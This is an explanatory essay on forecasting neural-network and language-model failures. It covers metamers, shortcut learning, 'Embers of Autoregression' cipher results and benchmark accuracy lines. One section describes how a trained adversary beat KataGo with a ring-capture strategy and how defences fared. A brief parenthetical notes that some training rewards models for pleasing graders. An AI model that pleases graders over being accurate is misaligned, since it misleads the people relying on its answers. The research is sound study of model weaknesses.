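Distortion experiments test differences that somebody has already thought of. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a method that doesn't require guessing the differences in advance. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow to a person. A model metamer is a sound or image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural one does.

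To make one, the researchers recorded the activations a(s) that a spoken word s produced at one stage of a network. They then started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the sound x to reduce

‖a(x) − a(s)‖ / ‖a(s)‖

The result was accepted only if the activations matched closely and the network still identified the same word. If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore when they recognise words, people should recognise the word too.

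Twenty listeners, choosing from 793 words, could recognise metamers from the early stages of two word-recognition networks. Metamers from the late stages sounded like noise, and the listeners almost never identified them correctly. Other networks usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers too. Each network had therefore learned to ignore differences that affected what people and other networks recognised.

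One remedy was adversarial training, which shows a network examples with small changes calculated to fool it. This made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but many from the late stages remained unrecognisable. Image networks trained on much larger collections produced metamers that were no more recognisable. Among 26 image networks, robustness to unfamiliar pictures did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were. At least in vision, more data can make a network more reliable without making it ignore the same things people do.

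A metamer is very unlikely to occur by chance in a real recording, because making one takes many small adjustments and access to the network's internal activity, though an attacker could make one deliberately. The two speech networks named only the word in the middle of a two-second clip, so we don't know how strongly the result applies to a full recogniser such as Whisper.

### Shortcuts

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" for a common cause of such differences. A system learns a rule that works on its training data and on tests from the same source, but the rule relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer. If nearly all the cow photographs in a collection show grass, a network can score well by recognising grass, and it may then miss a cow on a beach.

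*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* gives the example of an image network that OpenAI trained further on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The network's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2%, but its average accuracy on the same objects in seven other collections did not improve.

More data removes a shortcut only if it includes enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If a classifier identifies cows by the grass around them, pictures of cows on beaches would help, but another million pictures of cows on grass would not. Later versions of Whisper still transcribed silence as messages thanking viewers, probably because the extra recordings used to train them would have included more of the same closing captions.

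### A blind spot above human level

The board game Go is a good test of whether shortcuts disappear once a system is much better than people, because by the late 2010s the best programs could beat any professional. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned by playing millions of games against itself.

A group led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their program lost to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even with KataGo playing at a level above any human's. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. A person would have seen the danger, but KataGo played elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers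 and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and used it to beat leading programs without a computer's help.

KataGo probably misjudges ring-shaped groups because its training games contained few of them. Skilled players rarely build these rings, so a program that plays only against itself seldom sees them. It could learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that works for almost every shape except a ring. Training on more games would hardly help if they all lacked the same positions.

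The researchers later tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, another trained against a succession of new attackers, and a Go program they built with a different type of network. The defences helped against the known attack, and some made new attacks take more computation to find. But newly trained attackers still beat all three programs most of the time, in some cases with a variation on the ring. Training on examples of a known failure fixed those examples more reliably than the underlying weakness.

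The result means that a very high score, even one far above the human level, can't rule out failures of this kind. They may still be rare in ordinary recordings, where a speech recogniser normally has no opponent searching for its weaknesses.

### Which remaining failures could somebody have named?

When failures come from gaps in coverage, one can name them in advance and even estimate their size. OpenAI's researchers compared Whisper's error rate in each language with the hours of training speech in that language, and found that the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in data. As a formula, with c a constant:

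WER ≈ c × hours^(−1/4)

The amount of data accounted for 83% of the variation between languages on a logarithmic scale. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the formula predicts, perhaps because they are only distantly related to most of the training languages and have their own scripts. Nobody outside the companies can make similar predictions for accents, because developers seldom publish how many hours of each accent they used. Outsiders could therefore have predicted that recent recognisers would have accent gaps like those Metzger and colleagues found, but not how large the gaps would be.

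A fix for one failure can also cause another. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation systems, found that several current products transcribed whispered speech almost as well as normal speech, even though whispering is unusual. The test used 107 people who had read the same passage both ways. One version of Whisper had an error rate of 1.2% on normal speech and 2.1% on whispers. Another set-up added a speech detector in front of Whisper, which is the simplest remedy for invented sentences. Its error rate was 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers, and almost all the errors were missing words. Someone who knew how the detector worked could have predicted that it might mistake whispering for silence, but no one could have predicted this from a list of Whisper's training data.

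Loops and invented sentences also persisted after wider training, and research on machine translation had explained by 2019 how they could arise. The failure on repackaged speech could instead have been predicted from studies of people, which had shown since 2009 that listeners benefit from the added silences. Nothing in the recognisers' design or training would make them benefit too.

Metamers and the Go strategy were predictable only in outline. A network that reduces every two-second clip to one of 793 words must treat a vast number of different sounds alike, so it was bound to have metamers, though not necessarily ones that sound like noise to people. Gleave and others had already beaten programs that controlled simulated robots by training opponents against them, which made a similar weakness in Go plausible. But nobody is known to have predicted the ring specifically before a program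 found it by playing against KataGo repeatedly.

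## Can language-model errors be predicted from the training objective?

Whisper invents sentences because its decoder learned which text tends to follow which. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly the same thing, but without audio. For most of their training, they receive the beginning of a text and assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to make the token that came next in the text more probable. That probability is an LLM's main training objective, the quantity that training maximises.

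In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the clearest attempt to predict LLM errors from the training objective. They expected an LLM to be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, and more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected a probable input to help too, but less. These effects should appear even when a fixed rule determines the answer. For example, a person who can reverse the order of the words in a list can do so whether or not the result is a sensible sentence, but an LLM might do much worse when the result isn't sensible.

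### The recogniser's formula without the sound

The argument starts from the same rule that IBM used for speech. An LLM should produce the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule that is the output that maximises

P(input|output) P(output)

The first factor corresponds to a speech recogniser's acoustic model, except that the input is text instead of sound. The second corresponds to the recogniser's language model.

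When a rule determines the answer, the first factor is zero for every wrong output, so the second can't change the result. But a trained network probably won't estimate the first factor perfectly. It will give some wrong outputs a value slightly above zero, and the product of the two factors can then be higher for a very probable wrong output than for the right answer.

One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", written in a code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose the network's reading of the letters favours "owl" by 100 to 1, while ordinary English favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. Multiplied together, these odds favour "own" by 10 to 1, and GPT-4 did write "own". If more practice with the code raised the first ratio to 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would favour "owl" by 10 to 1.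 Rare tasks should therefore be harder, because a network with less practice has a noisier estimate of the odds from the letters and depends more on which word is likely in ordinary English.

The comparison with speech is not exact. Favouring probable words minimises errors when a recording is ambiguous, but a coded message has only one correct reading, so an LLM that favours them makes avoidable errors. The older recognisers also had a separate language model, which Lee and Chen could weaken by itself. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that an LLM computes the two factors separately, only that its errors should look as if it did. They therefore varied the text and the task instead.

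They expected the input to matter less because a network can usually apply what it has learned to new inputs. The exception is a task that depends on a fact about one particular input, such as a person's date of birth.

### Eleven tasks

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a short computer program could do perfectly. For the likely sentences they used a news site. They made unlikely ones by replacing some of the words with improbable ones and then shuffling the order. These are some of the results for GPT-4, from the version of June 2023:

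| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | Likely sentence | 97% | Unlikely sentence | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Likely sentence | 83% | Unlikely sentence | 2% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | Likely sentence | 83% | Unlikely sentence | 28% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Common word results | 76% | Rare word results | 67% |
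| Join one letter from each of seven words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply a number and add another | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Similar formula with no special use | 0% |
| Give a public figure's date of birth | Often mentioned online | 99% | Seldom mentioned | 23% |

GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but only 17% of the time when there were 29, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). The number 30 is more common in writing than 29.

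Sorting numbers is a good control for the possibility that reverse alphabetical order is simply harder, as it probably is for people. In a large collection of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as its reverse, whereas "descending order" was only about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order". The difference between directions almost disappeared when GPT-4 sorted numbers, with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

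The effect of input probability was uneven, as expected. It was very large for birthdays and small or absent for most other tasks. In two of the counting tests, results were slightly better for improbable inputs.

### A letter-shift cipher

The code in the "owl" example is one of 25 shift ciphers, which differ only in how many places each letter moves. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who can decode one shift can decode the others by counting back a different number of letters. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than the rest. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

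GPT-4 decoded 82% of likely sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded 51% with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with every uncommon shift. No ordinary idea of difficulty would make a shift of 2 so much harder than shifts of 1 and 3. Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was, falling from 51% for likely sentences to 13% for unlikely ones with a shift of 13.

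Encoding and decoding a message with a shift of 13 are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and a second shift returns each letter to where it started. GPT-4 was nevertheless right 51% of the time when decoding, where the output was a likely English sentence, and 21% when encoding, where the output was coded text. This supports the prediction that the probability of the output affects accuracy more than the probability of the input.

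Given an ordinary sentence about a university professor in a cipher with a shift of 10, GPT-4 wrote the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The network could extract almost nothing from the input, so its answer depended only on P(output), which is high for famous quotations. Whisper transcribes silence as "Thank you for watching!" for the same reason.

Other errors are harder to explain by frequency. GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", even though "decision" is a much more common word. The prompt had mentioned ciphers, and the researchers think the instructions influenced the answer. Frequency also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text they counted. OpenAI's training text may have had a different mix of shifts, but outsiders can't check.

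The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five LLMs were better at alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order, and at first-letter acronyms than second-letter ones. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned something closer to the general rule, but it still did best with a shift of 13.

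These results are strong evidence for the direction of the effects, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast them. The predictions and results appeared in the same paper, and other researchers had already reported that GPT-4 struggled with counting. A fairer test would use a model released after the predictions.

### A model trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It learned to work through problems in writing before answering, producing what is called a chain of thought. McCoy and his co-authors had suggested in 2023 that better prompts and larger models would raise accuracy without fully removing the effects of probability. The new model was a harder test of their theory because part of its training did not reward predicting the next word of a text.

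McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 was about as accurate on rare versions of the original tasks as on common ones. For example, it got 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms right. But its accuracy in decoding a shift cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

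The rare tasks might have become too easy to show a difference, so the researchers made two of them harder. They asked o1 to sort words that all began with "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also compared ciphers with a shift of 13, which is common, and a shift of 12. o1 did equally well on both when the answer was a likely sentence, but better with the shift of 13 when the answer was less likely.

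OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained, and this number differed even in some cases where accuracy didn't. o1 used more tokens when the answer was less probable in all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability. It also used far more tokens on rare versions of the acronym and shift cipher tasks than on common ones, although it got nearly all of both kinds of acronym right. For the other three pairs of tasks, the number of tokens was about the same.

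### What is left of the effect?

The scores for GPT-4 and o1 are now outdated. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment on the leading models of late 2025 or 2026, so the current size of the effect is unknown. Several later studies provide evidence on whether it still exists.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 LLMs on nine ciphers. The models were given three examples of a text and its coded form, and had to work out the rule and decode another text. An answer counted only if every character was right. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decoded 45% of the texts, and o1 decoded 41%. The models often replaced words with synonyms. Misreading a few letters would seldom turn a word into its synonym, so the models probably decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from its meaning.

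To test this, the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, making context less useful. Accuracy fell from 59% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 24% to 6% for o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The noise may also have made the texts harder in other ways, but accuracy changed in the direction expected from the training objective.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. R1 decoded a shift-cipher message correctly, but only after a long chain of thought in which it kept questioning the answer because the result "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a message, it worked out the right steps but gave a wrong final answer. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the theory, since improbable output took extra reasoning and encoding was harder than decoding.

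Research on smaller models suggests that the underlying tendency persists in next-word prediction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a task in which a model only has to copy a sequence of unrelated tokens, so their meaning can't help. Niu et al. (2025) found that accuracy on this task falls when the tokens are rare.

On short lists and simple ciphers, today's leading models are probably almost as accurate on rare versions of a task as on common ones, since o1 had already removed most of that gap. The length of their reasoning probably still differs somewhat. Errors are most likely when the answer is long and improbable, such as an unusual serial number that the model must reproduce exactly, and the model cannot check its work.

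### Where the prediction stops

A forecast from the training objective has to take account of every objective. Next-word prediction is the longest phase of training, but developers then train LLMs to follow instructions and solve problems, and McCoy and colleagues left those phases out of their first analysis. They say that o1 behaved as one would expect of a system with two kinds of training, better at following rules but still sensitive to probability. That is reasonable, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. If the effect shrinks, the new training explains it, and if the effect persists, the old training does. (Some later training rewards a model for pleasing whatever grades its answers, which creates a different problem.)

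Training in reasoning does not always help with tasks that have fixed rules, either. In the CipherBank tests, DeepSeek-R1 did much better overall than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. But on a cipher that reversed the text, R1 decoded 11% and V3 28%. Li and colleagues think reasoning models may overanalyse easy problems. Nobody could have predicted V3's better result on this cipher just from knowing that developers had rewarded R1 for reasoning well.

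Written reasoning can also reduce the weakness, and the training objective explains why. An LLM writes its answer in order and can't go back to change it. GPT-4 was asked for the price of a pen that costs $2 less than a pencil when the two together cost $2.50. It answered $1.25 when it had to give the answer before the explanation, but gave the correct answer of 25 cents when it explained first. McCoy and colleagues also found that spelling out the steps helped GPT-4 decode ciphers, though common shifts remained easier than rare ones.

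Tools help more than written reasoning, because a program that shifts letters works equally well whether or not the result is English. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two on artificial tasks with fixed rules, such as following a series of rearrangements or simulating a circuit. The LLMs got 17% to 45% right with written reasoning and 77% to 95% with tools. These figures don't measure the effect of probability, because some of the LLMs were small or older and LLMs can fail long tasks simply by losing track. They do show that a forecast about an LLM alone may not hold for a product that can run code.

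The theory also doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall. The same argument covers acronyms, where GPT-4's accuracy was 9 percentage points lower when the answer was improbable, and article swapping, where it was 81 points lower. The formula can't predict which task will show the larger drop, because that depends on how noisy the network's estimate of P(input|output) is for each task. Researchers have to measure that noise, at which point they are no longer predicting the failure.

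The formula also does not predict when an effect will vanish. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested how model size affects the learning of rare tasks. The researchers trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion adjustable weights and mixed examples of a special task into the training text at controlled rates. Larger models learned tasks that were too rare for smaller ones to learn. This is better evidence of cause than a count of phrases on the web, because the researchers set the frequency themselves. It also implies that a task can stop being too rare to learn when the model grows, even if the training text stays the same. In principle, a developer could use such experiments to estimate how common a task must be for a model of a given size to learn it, but outsiders would still lack the training text.

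Finally, these errors are less specific to the autoregressive objective than the title *Embers of Autoregression* suggests. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. The recognisers of the 1970s, which were not LLMs, also favoured likely word sequences. The composition of the training data may therefore matter more for predicting errors than the exact training objective.

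### Adding the study of mechanisms

Ku and colleagues argue that one should start with the objective but not stop there. (McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, a senior author of the original paper, are among them, so this is a development of the approach by people who already favoured it.) They borrow three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain in 1982:

- The computational level describes the problem that a system solves and the ideal solution.
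- The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations by which the system approximates that solution.
- The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, which in an LLM are its artificial neurons and the connections between them.

They compare this to bird flight. Aerodynamics limits how anything can fly, but some species flap and others soar, and we have to watch them to find out which. For LLMs, the training objective is a good place to start because people wrote it down, whereas nobody designed the methods the network learned. Any departures from the ideal solution show what needs explaining at the other two levels of analysis.

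For the shift cipher, one can predict at the computational level that probable sentences will be easier. An LLM might decode a sentence by counting through the alphabet, or by recalling the coded forms of whole words from its training data. These methods would fail on different inputs. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones, which led McCoy and colleagues to suspect that it had partly memorised common words. Tracing the calculation inside the network might show which methods it uses, and researchers could then predict which words would cause errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes a step towards this by looking for the parts of a network that copy common and rare tokens.

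The history of speech recognition supports this advice. Recognizers had trouble with casual pronunciation and with second speakers on a telephone because of components that IBM's formula doesn't include.

Ku and colleagues also describe cases in which LLMs and people make similar errors. Both are more likely to accept a logical argument as valid if its conclusion is believable. When GPT-4 was asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, its answers didn't add up to 1, and the deviations resembled those of human volunteers. An error that follows from the training objective can therefore be one that people also make. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on their eleven tasks. They expect people to be less sensitive to probability than LLMs, since a person can deliberately follow a rule, but they think people would probably also write "own" for "owl".

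### Predictions that newer models overturned

Other forecasts about LLMs were based on what the models supposedly lacked. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn meaning. To illustrate this, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got wrong answers, and argued that no model trained purely on language could solve the problem. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May of that year, before Bender and Koller's paper appeared at a conference in July. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test.

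Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in January 2022. He said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table will move if somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions when it came out in March 2023. (GPT-4 could also accept images, so it was not a pure test of what text contains.)

Both arguments resemble Pierce's in 1969, which assumed that a machine would need the kind of understanding people use. GPT-3's success at addition doesn't show that it understood numbers as people do, and Bender and Koller's philosophical argument about meaning may still be right. But the score they predicted from that argument was wrong.

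McCoy and colleagues predicted that one task would be harder for LLMs than another. They avoided the mistake of claiming that LLMs could never do the harder task, which is partly why their predictions have lasted longer. But their predictions are also less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, since "harder" might mean an accuracy of 2% or a few extra seconds of reasoning.

The 2023 paper made one bolder prediction. Because LLMs have no bodies, the researchers expected GPT-4 to fail at replacing each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, and it got none of 100 sentences right. Adding the keyboard layout to the prompt raised accuracy to 1%, and listing the correct replacement for each letter of the alphabet raised it to 12%. The typical number of wrong characters per sentence fell from 18 to 8 and then to 4, so missing knowledge of keyboards was part of the problem.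 But the lack of a body can't explain why GPT-4 still got 88% of the sentences wrong when it had all the information it needed.

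## Can failures be forecast from test results or from human intuition?

McCoy and colleagues based their predictions on how developers train LLMs. Most people who decide whether to rely on an LLM know little about its training. They have to guess how it will do on something new from its test scores or from the answers they have seen it give.

### What people infer from one answer

Someone who can answer college physics questions can nearly always do elementary arithmetic, and people expect much the same of machines. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such expectations with an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks in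 subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the answer to one question didn't change people's estimates for the other. The changes that did occur were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT distinguished them correctly 81% of the time. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

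An LLM's abilities don't always go together in the way people expect. Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, solved an economics problem about income and saving but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, respondents who saw the right answer became more confident that Llama-2 would answer the other question correctly.

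A better model can do worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But users who see it solve hard problems may also give it single-variable calculus problems, which it will get wrong, while users of the first model will probably stick to arithmetic.

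To compare real LLMs, Vafa and colleagues scored each estimate p against the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

score = y p + w (1 − y)(1 − p)

A larger w gives more weight to wrong answers and represents a more cautious user, who relies on the LLM only when p is at least w/(1 + w). Dividing by the highest possible score puts the results between 0 and 1. For a user with a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of eight LLMs, at 0.569. For a user with a threshold of 99%, it had the worst, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored 0.392.

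Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this is not very secure, since it rests on a difference of 0.013 between two models' scores over 500 sampled pairs of questions, and BERT supplied the estimates in place of people. But at the 99% threshold the scores depend almost entirely on wrong answers, so both imply that when a model was wrong, people would put its chance of being right at a little over 60%. Seeing one earlier answer evidently did little to help them spot either model's failures. Regular users see many more answers and may do better.

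### Are easy questions safe?

If LLMs failed as people do, users could avoid errors by asking only questions that people find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions and reformatting information. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

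Human ideas of difficulty were a useful guide to failure. Accuracy fell as the questions got harder, with a strong correlation in nearly every case. But errors persisted at almost every difficulty level. The one exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the easier science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMs that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail on "Add 3913 and 92".

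Checking the answers didn't make up for this. The earliest models often produced output that wasn't an answer, which users could easily see. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, much as Whisper writes a complete sentence where an older recogniser would write gibberish. Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' answers, and the markers reliably caught errors only in easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

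The study left out LLMs that use tools or reason at length before answering, so its error rates are out of date. The leading models of late 2026 get most easy questions of this kind right, and researchers now have to search for ones that cause errors.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google published in November 2026, with 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants.

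The researchers started each group from a question that at least one of five LLMs had got wrong in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to people. The test is therefore a collection of cases where intuition goes wrong, and it can't measure how often LLMs fail ordinary easy questions.

The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to get every variant in a group right every time, the five averaged 85.8%. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) attributes the best score on this measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

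Comparing a model's accuracy on individual answers with the share of groups it passes shows how its errors are distributed. To pass a group, a model must answer four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 right answers in total. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the model would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the groups. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain groups. A model with 97% accuracy makes about 65 errors in 2,176 answers. If it fails 14% of the groups, those errors fall in about 19 groups, with three to four errors in each on average.

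So even in a group of questions where the model is unreliable, it answers about four in five correctly. A user who tries one of these questions once will usually see a right answer and conclude that the model can do the task. The problem was more extreme in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve LLMs as tools for medical assessment, where several models that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another.

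Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Since 58% of the questions include a picture, most errors would have been visual even if pictures were no harder than text, but the share would have been smaller than 73%.

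Other tests support the finding. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in LLMs on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the regions in a drawing, while the best of six LLMs, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. The six LLMs tended to solve different puzzles, so one LLM's failures were a poor guide to another's. Newer models have since replaced all six.

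Human intuition is probably least reliable for tasks like these because people see without noticing any steps, which makes it hard to judge how much work seeing takes. People can use intuition to make a forecast about a question nobody has asked before, with almost no information, but they will mostly name failures that a person might also make. Kelly and colleagues chose their categories by starting with errors that users had already posted on social media, rather than by intuition. Google is now offering prizes to members of the public who find everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

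### Accuracy on the line

Test scores can support a more exact forecast. Suppose researchers have tested many models on familiar data and on a new collection. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the two sets of scores often lie very close to a straight line, after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The slope a and the constant b depend on the two datasets.

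One example uses ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later collection of photographs that other researchers built by following ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a = 0.946 and b = −0.309 for this pair. For a network that labels 80% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, the forecast is

- Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.842
- 0.946 × 0.842 − 0.309 = 0.487
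- Φ(0.487) = 0.687

The network should therefore get about 69% of the new photographs right. A network with 90% on ImageNet should get about 82%.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found that the line usually stayed the same when they changed the type of model, the length of training or the amount of training data. Across 219 ImageNet models, it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the transformed scores. The size of the drop can't be guessed from human performance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, people did about equally well on the original test and on rebuilt versions, while the machines did worse on the rebuilt ones. (Effective robustness, the measure OpenAI used for Whisper, is the distance of a system from such a line.)

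Miller and colleagues proved that a line must appear in a simple artificial case. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and each model separates them with a flat boundary. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor r and their width by a factor t, and the centres also shift in a random direction. The slope of the line is r/t. The random shift has little effect because, with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a model uses to tell the classes apart.

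This proof also explains why the line can fail when somebody who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Accuracy on familiar data may then be almost useless for predicting accuracy on the new data. The attack on KataGo was similar, because the attacking program had trained against KataGo.

### Using agreement when nobody knows the answers

To draw the line, researchers need correct answers for the new data, and with those they could measure accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without correct answers. Two networks agree on a photograph if they give it the same label, and researchers can count how often this happens without knowing the right label. When accuracy falls on a line, agreement between pairs of networks does too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and constant.

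A forecaster can therefore run several networks on both collections, fit a line to their agreement, and use that line to forecast accuracy. The agreement line for ImageNetV2 has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For the network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the forecast is 71%, two points higher than the forecast from the line based on correct answers.

The best version of this method had an average error of between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on each of eight collections where accuracy followed a line. On two where it didn't, the average error was about 5 points. Agreement didn't follow a line there either, which would have warned the forecaster. The method seems to work only for neural networks. With other kinds of model, the line for agreement had a different slope from the line for accuracy.

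### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception is the detection of tumours in images of breast tissue. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

How well the line fits also depends on the kind of change made to the images. The line accounted for 44% of the variation in scores when Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Extra training data can also put a model on a different line. Networks trained on ImageNet before they learned to identify animals in wildlife photographs followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs.

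The relationship can even reverse, so that models that score better on familiar data score worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contains errors and many features are irrelevant to the right answer. Shortcuts can have the same effect.

Speech recognisers don't all show the same relationship between performance on clean speech and performance in noise either. The four machines in the German noise experiment did about equally well on clean speech but very differently in noise. Using three of them to forecast the fourth would have worked poorly, because they had learned from very different data.

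To use these methods, a forecaster needs a sample of the new data, though not the correct answers, and several models trained on similar data. The methods predict a model's average performance on the sample, not which items it will get wrong. They also cover only situations that somebody has already thought to sample. Google's engineers, for example, could not have drawn a line for long recordings without first collecting some.

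### Forecasts for single questions

A user usually wants to know whether an LLM will get one particular question right. The difficulty ratings in the 2024 study are a simple way to forecast this, with one number for each question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by some of the same researchers, replaces that number with a profile.

One method rates test questions on 18 scales, each with a rubric for a different demand that a question can make. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists 16 of these scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, attention, and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o reads each question and rates it from 0 to 5 on every scale. A separate program, the assessor, learns from a model's past results how success depends on the ratings, and estimates the model's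 chance of success on a new question.

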